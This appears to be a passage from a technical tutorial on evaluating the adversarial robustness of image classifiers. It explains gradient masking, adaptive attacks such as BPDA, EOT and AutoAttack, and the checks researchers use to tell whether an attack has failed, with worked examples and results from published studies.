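$$L=\log(1+e^{-m}),\qquad \frac{dL}{dm}=-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\approx-e^{-m}$$

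The slope's magnitude is about 0.007 at a margin of 5 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at a margin of 20. Neither is a problem for PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient and so moves just as far on a tiny gradient as on a large one. At a margin of 120, the magnitude is about 8 × 10⁻⁵³. This is below the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores it as zero, which has no sign, and the attack stops. A margin loss, which takes −m as the quantity to increase, has a slope of −1 at every margin.

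Mucsányi and colleagues list distillation as the first defence against adversarial examples. Its designers trained one network, used its output probabilities as labels for a second, and trained both with a "temperature" T, a number that divides the logits before they become probabilities. After training, they set T back to 1. Suppose T is 20 during training and the divided margin reaches 6, which gives the true class a probability of 99.8%. The undivided margin is then 120. At T = 1, the cross-entropy gradient at this input therefore vanishes, but the network has the same adversarial examples as at T = 20, because dividing every logit by the same number never changes which class comes first.

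Papernot and colleagues worked around the missing gradient by attacking an imitation of the network. Carlini and Wagner later showed that defensive distillation also fails against optimisation-based attacks. Their loss compares logits directly, so saturated probabilities do not affect it. According to Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, their result established the arms race between attacks and defences.

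Saturation can occur in undefended classifiers. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a bubble on a ballot paper was marked or blank. The task is easy, and some networks became almost completely certain of their answers. The researchers ran 20 steps of PGD with the cross-entropy loss on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles. On a ResNet-20, a common type of image network, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 bubbles. On a smaller network, it was zero for all the marked bubbles and none of the blank ones. The researchers believe they are the first to report gradient masking in classifiers with no defence.

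In the case they worked through by hand, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, a margin of about 98. The probability of the wrong class is then about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which they treat as too small to store. In fact, 32-bit arithmetic can represent a number that small, though with little precision. For the gradient at the image to be exactly zero, something else must also happen. For example, the hardware may round such numbers to zero, or small weights may shrink the gradient further during backpropagation. This does not affect their measurements, because they observed the zeros directly.

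Mahmood and colleagues then used a stronger version of PGD to compare the cross-entropy loss with a margin loss. The table shows the measured robust accuracy of two ResNet-20 networks at different limits. One was trained only on clear cases, and the other was also trained on artificial marks close to the borderline.

| Training data | Loss used by the attack | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
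| Clear cases | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear cases | Margin | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| With borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With borderline marks | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 255/255 the attacker can replace the whole picture, so the true robust accuracy must be zero, and both cross-entropy figures in that column are badly wrong. At 4/255 the network trained with borderline marks failed completely, which the cross-entropy attack partly concealed. The network trained on clear cases resisted both attacks at that limit, even though its cross-entropy gradient was zero on every bubble tested. A model can therefore have masked gradients and still be robust to small changes.

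### Flat confidence in CCAT

CCAT's training target is almost uniform over the outer half of the allowed region, which leaves little slope for an attacker trying to raise the probability of a wrong class. Let r be the size of the change as a share of ε. With ten classes and the published settings, the target for each wrong class has a slope of (1 − r)⁹, which falls from 1 at the clean image to 0.075 a quarter of the way out and 0.002 halfway. Stutz and colleagues describe the prediction near the edge of the region as "almost flat".

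Their random starts often land in this flat part. Each start has a random direction and a length drawn uniformly between zero and ε, so half of the starts fall in the outer half of that range.

A small slope alone would not stop PGD. But where the target is flat, any slope in the trained network probably comes from small irregularities, and its sign need not point towards a distant region where the network is confidently wrong. A run with backtracking can then spend its iterations near its starting point. A run from the clean image starts where the target rises fastest and can follow that rise outwards. This could explain why a random start did so much worse than a zero start on SVHN.

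That explanation is an inference from the published formula and the comparison of attack settings, not one that Stutz and colleagues offer. Their MNIST results fit it less well. The training target has the same shape on MNIST, yet a random start reached an error of 3.7% and a zero start 4.6%. The flat target may matter only when combined with another factor, such as the much larger limit on MNIST or how closely each network follows its target.

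Whatever the cause, the SVHN figures show gradient masking against one kind of attack. Attacks that started from zero found confident mistakes that attacks with a random start had missed on the same network, so the gradients at the random starting point did not lead to those mistakes.

### Masking that training produces

Masking can also arise by accident during training, even when the network has no rounding, randomness or long chains of computation. The best-known case is adversarial training with single-step examples, which is attractive because it takes less computation than training against a multi-step attack such as PGD. Mucsányi and colleagues count T + 1 forward and backward passes per batch for training against PGD with T steps, so a 7-step attack takes eight times as much computation per batch as ordinary training, and a single-step attack only twice as much. Networks trained on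 single-step examples resist single-step attacks very well, but Mądry and colleagues found that they do not resist PGD.

A single-step attack assumes that the loss changes linearly between the clean image and the perturbation limit. Training can lower the loss on the attack's images by making the network correct everywhere within that limit, or merely by curving the loss so that the linear approximation is poor. For example, if the loss rises over the first half of the distance and falls back over the second, the single step lands past the peak, where the loss is low, while PGD with smaller steps can stop near the peak.

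Training against several steps of PGD makes such shortcuts harder, but it does not rule them out. TRADES is a widely used variant of adversarial training with the loss

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The second, weighted by β, measures how far an attack can move the network's output from its output on the clean image. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ten networks with identical settings but different random seeds on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. Seven met the criterion for masking, which was accuracy at least 8 points higher under 10-step PGD than under Square Attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients. Two of the networks are compared below, where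 AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that includes Square Attack.

| Network | Clean images | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable network is more accurate than the other on clean images and under PGD, but only about half as accurate under AutoAttack. Researchers commonly keep the version of a network with the highest PGD accuracy, as Li and colleagues did here, and this favours masked networks.

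Masking depends heavily on the settings. All ten networks showed it at β = 1, and none did at β = 6. Doubling the batch size at the original β also removed it. On CIFAR-10 masking was much rarer, appearing in one of six runs at β = 1 and in none at 3 or 6. The result of a sound test on one TRADES network may therefore not hold for another trained in the same way, though this is no reason to distrust every TRADES network.

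To see when masking set in, Li and colleagues tracked a quantity called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. For an attack that has reached the point xᵏ, with ℓ for the loss, it is

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\ \nabla_x\ell(x^k)\big\rangle$$

This is how much further the loss would rise, judging by the gradient at xᵏ, if the attack moved to the best permitted point. A value near zero means the attack has converged. In the two-input example without rounding, with the negative of the score as the loss, FOSC is 0.24 after two of the four steps and 0 at the end. With rounding, it is 0 before the attack has moved, because the gradient is zero. FOSC can therefore reveal a jagged loss on which the attack fails to converge, but not a gradient that has disappeared.

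In one unstable run, FOSC rose sharply from epoch 102 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while accuracy under PGD hardly changed. Around the same time, the network's accuracy on attacked training images rose to match its accuracy on clean ones and in some epochs exceeded it, so the changes meant to mislead the network were helping it. The gradient of the second term in the loss spiked, while that of the first stayed fairly steady. Li and colleagues conclude that the second term lets the network overfit to the training attack, because it compares two of the network's outputs with each other and never with the correct label. This explanation is plausible, but the most detailed evidence for it is the timing of events in a single run.

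Some of their networks recovered without intervention. In the case they describe, clean accuracy dipped slightly and FOSC fell almost to zero within the same epoch. They attribute this to a difficult batch that forced a large change in the weights. They could cause a similar recovery by adding random noise to ten batches of training images.

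## Building an attack that fits the defence

A tester designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence, with full knowledge of how that defence works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues built new attacks on thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and found all of them much less robust than their designers had reported. The new attacks used only well-known techniques, so the original testers could have built them too. Most of the original mistakes were in how testers defined success, the objective, the gradients or the search settings, and a tester can check these in that order.

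### Defining success

With a reject option based on confidence, as in CCAT, the altered image x′ must get a wrong label, pass the threshold and stay within the limit:

$$\arg\max_k f_k(x')\ne y,\qquad \max_k f_k(x')\ge\tau,\qquad \|x'-x\|\le\epsilon$$

Other defences add a separate detector, which the attacker must also get past. Asymmetrical adversarial training, one of the thirteen, has a detector for each class and accepts a label only if that label's detector gives a high enough score. An attacker therefore has to fool only the classifier and one detector. Some defences add "dummy" classes that the system converts back into real labels. An image that lands in the true label's dummy class is still classified correctly, so *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does not count it as a success.

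If a defence is random, one wrong answer proves little. A classifier built on generative models, also among the thirteen, misclassified unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time, so anyone could "break" it by submitting the same image repeatedly. The tester needs to decide in advance how often an attack must work to count as a success. Athalye and colleagues required ten wrong answers out of ten against some defences. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) averaged accuracy over five runs instead.

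### Choosing an objective

Success is all or nothing, so a gradient search needs a substitute that changes gradually. Tramèr and colleagues call an objective consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With z for the logits, p for the probabilities and π for the order of the classes from highest logit to lowest, the main candidates are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{cross-entropy:}\quad & -\log p_y=-z_y+\log\textstyle\sum_j e^{z_j}\\
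\text{logit margin:}\quad & \max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y\\
\text{difference of logits ratio (DLR):}\quad & -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}\\
\text{wrong-class confidence:}\quad & \max_{k\ne y}p_k
\end{aligned}$$

Cross-entropy, the usual starting point, is not consistent even for an ordinary classifier. If the true class of a ten-class problem has a probability of 0.11 and the other nine share the rest equally, the prediction is correct but the cross-entropy is 2.2. If the true class has 0.45 and one wrong class has 0.50, the prediction is wrong, yet the cross-entropy is only 0.8. The logit margin avoids this because it is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong.

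The objectives also respond differently to the scale of the logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the true class first, the cross-entropy is 0.14, the margin is −2 and the DLR is −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish, as in defensive distillation. The margin becomes −200 and still works, though a more extreme scale could in principle defeat it too. The DLR stays at −0.5 because its numerator and denominator grow by the same factor.

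Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network with this problem. An attack using cross-entropy as its loss left it with 79.7% accuracy, while one using a version of the DLR left it with 41.2%. Across 43 networks, the same search left an average accuracy of 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin and 48.5% with the DLR. On individual networks, the margin was up to 21 points worse than the DLR and never more than 5 points better. The DLR is therefore the safer default for a classifier that always outputs a class.

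None of these three objectives suits a defence that rejects low-confidence predictions. Suppose a search has found two altered versions of an image in a four-class problem, and the rejection threshold is 0.6.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Probabilities of the wrong classes | 0.33, 0.32, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Cross-entropy | 3.22 | 1.90 |
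| Logit margin | 2.11 | 1.61 |
| DLR | 33.8 | 0.59 |
| Wrong-class confidence | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Outcome | rejected | accepted with a wrong label |

The first three objectives are higher for version A, which fails. Only wrong-class confidence, which Stutz and colleagues used against CCAT, is higher for version B. But its gradient is proportional to the probability being raised, so it almost vanishes when that probability is tiny. Maximising the logarithm of the confidence solves this, because the logarithm ranks images in the same order and keeps a useful gradient.

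The designers of asymmetrical adversarial training did build an adaptive attack, but its objective was inconsistent. Once the classifier was wrong, the attack raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes, even if that detector did not belong to the class the classifier had chosen. Tramèr and colleagues instead fixed a target class t and used

$$L(x',t)=\begin{cases} z_t-\max_{i\ne t}z_i & \text{while this is below a small constant }\kappa\\ h_t(x') & \text{afterwards}\end{cases}$$

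where h_t is the score of the detector for class t. The search first makes the classifier choose t and then raises the score of the one detector that matters. They ran it once for each wrong class and kept the best result. With a threshold that rejected 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. A second version of the defence fell from 55% to 37%, below what ordinary adversarial training achieves.

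Attacking each wrong class in turn often helps against ordinary classifiers too. Croce and Hein found the targeted DLR attack stronger than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by as much as 12 points. The untargeted attack was usually slightly better on MNIST.

A detector may also rely on quirks of common attacks. One of the thirteen defences adds noise to an image and checks how the logits change. This catches PGD, which produces unusually confident images, and some other attacks that produce images very close to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues instead minimised the distance between the attacked image's logits and those of a clean image from another class. The designers had claimed a 71% detection rate, but the detector caught only 17% of these images, and none once the attack also accounted for the noise.

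### Making the gradients usable

If part of a defence has no useful derivative, the attacker can replace it while computing the gradient. A network computes its output in a forward pass, and the computer then obtains the gradient in a backward pass that multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which keeps the real defence on the forward pass and uses a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. If a preprocessing step g changes the image very little, the stand-in can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

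$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

The attacker processes the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the processed image, and uses it to update the original. In the earlier example with rounded inputs, this gives the gradient (2, −1) instead of (0, 0). PGD then takes the same four steps as it would without rounding and reaches (0.34, 0.86), where the rounded score is −0.3.

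BPDA also works for a step in the middle of a network, as long as the attacker can find a differentiable function close to it. This approximation makes each gradient slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more iterations. The forward pass must still use the real step. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation on both passes, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

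Athalye and colleagues also used BPDA against a defence that transforms ImageNet pictures before classifying them, for example by JPEG compression or by rebuilding them from small patches of clean images. Its designers reported accuracy above 60% for the strongest versions. The attack used the identity function as the stand-in for the transformation when computing gradients, and averaged the gradients where the transformation was random. It reduced the strongest version's accuracy to 0% at the smallest perturbation limit the designers had considered.

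BPDA works poorly when no smooth function resembles the non-differentiable step. K-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen defences, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the loss jumps between small plateaus and the gradient at one point gives no information about the loss beyond that plateau. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations at each step of the attack. This reduced the defence's accuracy under attack from 13.1% to 0% on an ordinary network and from 50.0% to 0.16% on an adversarially trained one.

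Sometimes the attacker can remove the step that disrupts the gradients. A defence based on error-correcting codes applied a sigmoid and then logarithms to its networks' outputs, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed these operations for the attack and switched to the margin loss. Accuracy under attack fell from a reported 57% to below 20%. It fell below 5% when they also targeted each wrong class, restarted the attack five times and kept any adversarial example found during the search.

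When a defence runs a long chain of computation, Athalye and colleagues suggest a change of variable. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and the defence's transformation g leaves its outputs unchanged, i.e. g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then search over z without needing the derivative of g. For Defense-GAN, h is the generator.

Random defences require averaging. Expectation over transformation (EOT) maximises the average result over the random transformations t that the defence may apply, using

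$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))]=\mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

In the earlier example, where the gradient from one random draw points the right way 55% of the time, the average of 100 draws does so about 84% of the time, and the average of 400 about 98%. The computation per step grows in proportion to the number of draws.

ME-Net, another of the thirteen, discards random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its designers attacked it using BPDA with many restarts but did not average the gradients within each run. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced this attack, then averaged the gradients over 40 random draws at each step. Averaging lowered accuracy from 35% to 15% on an ordinary network and from 50% to 32% on an adversarially trained one. Restarts could not replace averaging because each run still followed unreliable gradients.

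Averaging the perturbations from separate attacks is no substitute for including the defence in every step of one attack. Mixup inference blends each input with randomly chosen images before classifying it. Its designers averaged the perturbations from several PGD attacks and reported about 57% accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step of one attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the same network's 42.5% without the defence.

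### Tuning the search

Even with a good objective and usable gradients, a search can fail because of its settings. The ensemble-diversity defence trains several networks together and encourages them to disagree about the wrong classes. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01 against PGD with only 10 iterations and a step size of ε/10. Tramèr and colleagues saw no sign that this defence masked gradients, so they began by changing only the settings.

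| Attack, with each change added to the previous ones | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Designers' settings | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| That attack repeated a few times | 0% |

The first change required no extra computation and removed 22 points. Ten steps of ε/10 can move a pixel value by at most ε, but the permitted range is 2ε wide, so a run that starts near one end cannot reach the other. This may also explain why the designers had more success with an attack that differed from PGD only in starting from the unaltered image.

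The last attack in the table, by Brendel and Bethge, works in the opposite direction from PGD. It starts from a misclassified image well outside the perturbation limit and follows the decision boundary back towards the original image. This let it find adversarial examples that PGD had missed. Running several similar variants of PGD, as the designers had done, adds much less to an evaluation than running a different kind of attack.

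No fixed step size works best for every network, so Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to adjust its own. It adds momentum to PGD and starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the objective, or if the step wasn't halved at the last checkpoint and the best value hasn't improved since. After halving, it returns to the best point so far. In a run of 100 iterations the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores widely at first and refines later. Backtracking, which Stutz and colleagues used on CCAT, also shrinks the step when progress stops, but it checks at every iteration.

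APGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks with the cross-entropy loss and on 35 with the DLR loss. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, on which PGD with a fixed step of 2ε did best. Croce and Hein suggest that such large steps turn PGD into something like an informed random search.

The starting point matters most when the objective has flat regions. A tester should try both the unaltered image and random points, since CCAT and ordinary adversarial training responded so differently to the two. The number of iterations should depend on whether the search is still making progress. Athalye and colleagues object to arbitrary limits on an attacker's computation because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than an otherwise equal one that takes one second.

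### Plotting error against effort

To see whether a search has run long enough, a tester can record the first iteration at which it succeeds on each image, then plot the share of images broken so far against the number of iterations. For a defence that rejects inputs, a success must satisfy the full condition, and the vertical axis should show the confidence-thresholded error. A logarithmic horizontal axis makes it easier to see a late rise, such as the one on CCAT between 200 and 1,000 iterations. APGD needs a separate run for each iteration budget, because the budget determines its checkpoints.

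A second plot shows the pooled error after 1, 2, 5, 10 and more restarts. The order of the runs is arbitrary, so averaging the curve over several random orders removes some of the noise. Plotting the average objective also helps, because it may still be rising when the error looks flat.

If the error is still rising at the end, the attack has not converged and the reported robustness is too high. A plateau means that running the same search for longer would probably find little more, but a different search might still find adversarial examples. An attack with a zero gradient, for example, produces a completely flat curve. PGD on the ensemble-diversity defence levelled off at 10% accuracy after 250 iterations, although the true figure was 0%. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven fixed step sizes on well-known adversarially trained networks, and every run levelled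 off at a lower loss than APGD reached.

A flat restart curve is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each new run has a 14% chance of breaking a particular image, twenty runs will all fail about 5% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they will all fail 82% of the time.

### AutoAttack and its limits

Croce and Hein combined APGD with two existing attacks to make AutoAttack, a standard test with no settings for the tester to choose. It runs four attacks in order and passes on only the images that have survived so far:

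1. APGD on cross-entropy, for 100 iterations.
2. APGD on a targeted version of the DLR, for 100 iterations against each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, again with nine target classes.
4. Square Attack, a black-box search that changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help, with up to 5,000 queries.

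For target class t, the second attack maximises

$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}$$

APGD adjusts its own step size, and the other settings stay the same for every network and dataset. Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components. AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. For the exception, it came within 0.03 points of a result obtained using PGD with 180 restarts. The table shows the accuracy of four networks under each attack.

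| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss, CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| K-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |

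Three of the four attacks failed badly on at least one network, but they never all failed on the same one. The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable, always less than 12 points behind the best of the four.

Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) measured what each attack in the set adds in *Less Is More?*, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On a large adversarially trained network, the first attack succeeded on 28.6% of images and the first two together on 32.2%. Adding FAB and Square Attack did not increase the success rate, but it raised the average number of passes through the network from 1,440 to 6,683 per image. The pattern was almost the same on two other robust networks. On a fourth network, with masked gradients, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%.

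A tester who already knows that a CIFAR-10 network has useful gradients could therefore stop after the second attack. But testers often run AutoAttack to find out whether the gradients are useful, and Square Attack provides the evidence. The result may also not apply to other datasets, since Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested.

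*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) is a public ranking of robust networks that uses AutoAttack. It excludes three kinds of defence that AutoAttack cannot test reliably: those with zero gradients, those with random components and those that run an optimisation loop for each input. AutoAttack warns the user when a network has any of these features. According to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, it has checked for unsuitable cases automatically since September 2021.

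Another warning sign is when Square Attack does much better than the gradient-based attacks before it. This happened with K-Winners-Take-All. When Croce and colleagues increased the number of Square Attack runs from 1 to 30, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. AutoAttack had correctly shown that the defence was weak, but the accuracy it reported was more than twice what remained after this simple follow-up attack.

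Croce and Hein have a separate version of their automatic attack for random defences, which averages 20 gradients per step and omits FAB. It reduced ME-Net's accuracy to 18.2% without adversarial training and 26.3% with it, while the attack Tramèr and colleagues built by hand reduced it to 15% and 32%. The two teams may have tested different networks, but the automatic attack was clearly competitive here. Black-box attacks help less with random defences, and *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) warns that they can be weak against randomised groups of networks that mask gradients.

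The standard version of AutoAttack also has no rule for rejected inputs. Against CCAT, which rejects low-confidence inputs, it would count a wrong but unsure answer as a success and stop working on that image. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no fixed attack can be enough, since someone can always build a weak defence that blocks it. AutoAttack is best treated as a minimum test, as Croce and Hein also describe it.

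### Simple attacks on complicated defences

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result is not a failure rate for defences in general. But they did not choose the defences based on whether the attacks worked, and the designers of twelve confirmed the findings. Many of the original testers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it. Others had combined so many terms in one objective that improving one term could make another worse.

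The new attacks were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced. EMPIR, for example, takes a majority vote among three networks with different numerical precision. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 iterations of PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities. This average does not exactly match the majority vote, because an attacker needs to fool only two of the three networks, but the attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

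The contrast is clearest with the detector in *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*. It rejects an image if random noise changes the classifier's output too much, which suggests that the image is close to a decision boundary. It also rejects an image if an attack needs too many steps to change its label, which suggests that the image is too far from one. The designers tested the detector with a four-term objective, and two of the terms needed BPDA. Their version of PGD also didn't take the sign of the gradient, so its steps became tiny wherever the network was confident. At ε = 0.1 it succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and 32% with the margin loss, an unusually large gap.

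Tramèr and colleagues replaced all this with a search along a line:

1. Run 100 steps of ordinary PGD to find a confident adversarial example.
2. Take the point halfway between it and the original image, and apply both of the detector's checks.
3. If the point is too far from the boundary, move towards the original. If it is too close, move back towards the adversarial example.
4. Keep halving the interval until a point passes both checks. If a point fails both, start again with a new adversarial example.

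Every point on the line stays within the limit because both ends do. The attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% and on ImageNet to below 1%, and the detector caught none of the altered images. An earlier version tried 1,000 points along the line and sometimes failed. The attack was simple enough for Tramèr and colleagues to see that the points were too far apart, and the halving search fixed the problem.

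## Checking whether the attack failed

A tester who has built an attack for a particular defence still has to find out whether the attack works. Athalye and colleagues list five results that point to masked gradients:

- a single-step attack beats an iterative one
- a black-box attack beats a white-box one
- an attack with no limit on the change does not reach 100% success
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss
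- a larger limit does not raise the success rate

None of these could happen if every search found the worst permitted change, so a tester who sees one knows that at least one search missed it.

Carlini and colleagues include the same comparisons in a longer checklist, but call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They think some useless defences would probably satisfy every item, and note that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues does not satisfy them all.

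### Single-step and iterative attacks

The check that takes the least compute is to run the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alongside PGD. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, so it should cause the model to misclassify more images. If FGSM does better, PGD has probably become stuck at a small local maximum of the loss that FGSM's longer step jumped over.

PGD can also fail because of poor settings, such as the small step size in the original evaluation of the ensemble-diversity defence. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the objective at each iteration for a single image. The objective should improve at almost every iteration. If it fluctuates, a smaller step size may help.

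A good result means little if the gradient is zero. On the rounded classifier from earlier, both attacks stay where they start, so neither does better than the other.

### Larger limits and unlimited changes

The tester then repeats the attack with several limits on how much the input may change. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the limit, so if the measured accuracy rises, the attack has missed changes at the larger limit that it found at the smaller one. This happened with one of Mahmood and colleagues' ballot-reading networks and with CCAT on SVHN in the 2019 preprint.

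The limits should extend to sizes at which robustness is impossible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L-infinity limit of 0.5 can turn every image into the same plain grey picture. The network must give that picture one label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right on at most 10% of the images. At a limit of 1, which permits any image, accuracy should be zero. Carlini and colleagues give a similar bound for MNIST under L2, where at least half of the digits have a digit of another class within a distance of 9.

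A tester can also make this check useless by accident. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of quantum attention models, runs four automatic checks for masking and allows no robustness claim for a model that fails any of them. All 50 models passed. But one check requires the loss to rise steadily with the limit, on a curve that carries over the best changes from smaller limits. Because that curve can't fall, every model passes the check. The study also reports the separate PGD runs, and in 5 of 40 distinct cases their loss fell somewhere as the limit grew. The four checks also used only one image per model.

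Gradient masking is still possible when accuracy falls steadily to zero as the allowed perturbation grows. An attack may succeed easily when it can make large changes but still miss most of the adversarial examples close to the image.

### Random sampling

Random sampling uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot affect it. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation limit. Carlini and colleagues suggest starting with large random changes and, after each success, searching only among smaller ones. They recommend doing this for about a hundred images, with a few hundred thousand samples each. If sampling finds a misclassified point for an image where PGD found none, then PGD missed an adversarial example.

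If a random search finds no adversarial example, that is very weak evidence of robustness, as a linear classifier shows. Suppose all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image affect the score equally strongly. An attacker who follows the gradient moves each number by ε in the harmful direction, and the 3,072 effects add up. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about 55 (the square root of 3,072) times the effect of one number. The best of 100,000 random tries achieves a little over four times that total, or about 8% of what the gradient attack achieves.

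Against a random defence, a success may also be a fluke, so the tester has to submit each successful image again.

### Gradient-free attacks

A gradient-free attack searches more cleverly than random sampling but still needs only the model's outputs. Uesato and colleagues used one called SPSA, which estimates the slope from changes of a finite size:

1. Draw a random vector v with +1 or −1 for each number in the image.
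2. Measure the loss at x + δv and at x − δv, where δ is a small fixed distance.
3. Divide the difference by 2δ and multiply by v to get one estimate of the gradient.
4. Average many such estimates, take a step, and project the result back within the limit.

On the classifier that rounds its two inputs, the true gradient at (0.5, 0.7) is zero. When SPSA uses δ = 0.1, the vector (1, 1) gives scores of 0.4 and 0.2, so the estimate is (1, 1). The vector (1, −1) gives scores of 0.6 and 0, so the estimate is (3, −3). The average of the two estimates is (2, −1), which is the classifier's gradient without rounding. With δ = 0.01, all four scores are 0.3 and the estimate is zero. SPSA can therefore fail for the same reason as PGD if the tester chooses too small a δ.

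Square Attack, the last of the four attacks in AutoAttack, doesn't estimate a gradient. Its L-infinity version starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, with every value at one end of the permitted range. It then tries random squares, setting the values inside each one to either end of the range, and the squares get smaller as the search goes on.

In *Square Attack* (2019), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested their attack on the MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L-infinity changes, using an L2 limit of 2.5 instead.

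| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD, 1 run | 69.2% |
| PGD, 10 runs | 51.3% |
| PGD, 100 runs | 36.0% |
| SignHunter, a black-box attack | 94.9% |
| Square Attack, 1 run | 2.4% |

PGD needed many restarts here because its gradients were poor, and even 100 runs missed about a third of the images that one run of Square Attack broke. The same researchers also attacked two other defences, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing. On MNIST, one run of PGD reduced their accuracies to 62.4% and 70.6%, 10,000 restarts reduced them to 4.1% and 5.0%, and a single run of Square Attack reduced them to 6.1% and 2.6%. Neither defence was robust, although breaking them with PGD took a lot of computation.

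The SignHunter result shows how this check can mislead. SignHunter tries only the corners of a box that fits inside the L2 limit, so it misses nearly everything within that limit. A tester who used it as the only black-box attack would have seen PGD easily outperform it and found no sign of masking.

Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because two attacks with similar average success rates may break different images. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Uesato and colleagues found that SPSA broke only 0.2% of images that PGD had missed, as one would expect if the gradients are useful. CCAT did worse in the preprint, where the black-box attacks beat PGD by a wide margin on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.06.

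*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) applies the check to several defences. Training methods that give more weight to certain images tended not to improve accuracy under SPSA, and the paper concludes that their gains under other attacks come from obfuscated gradients.

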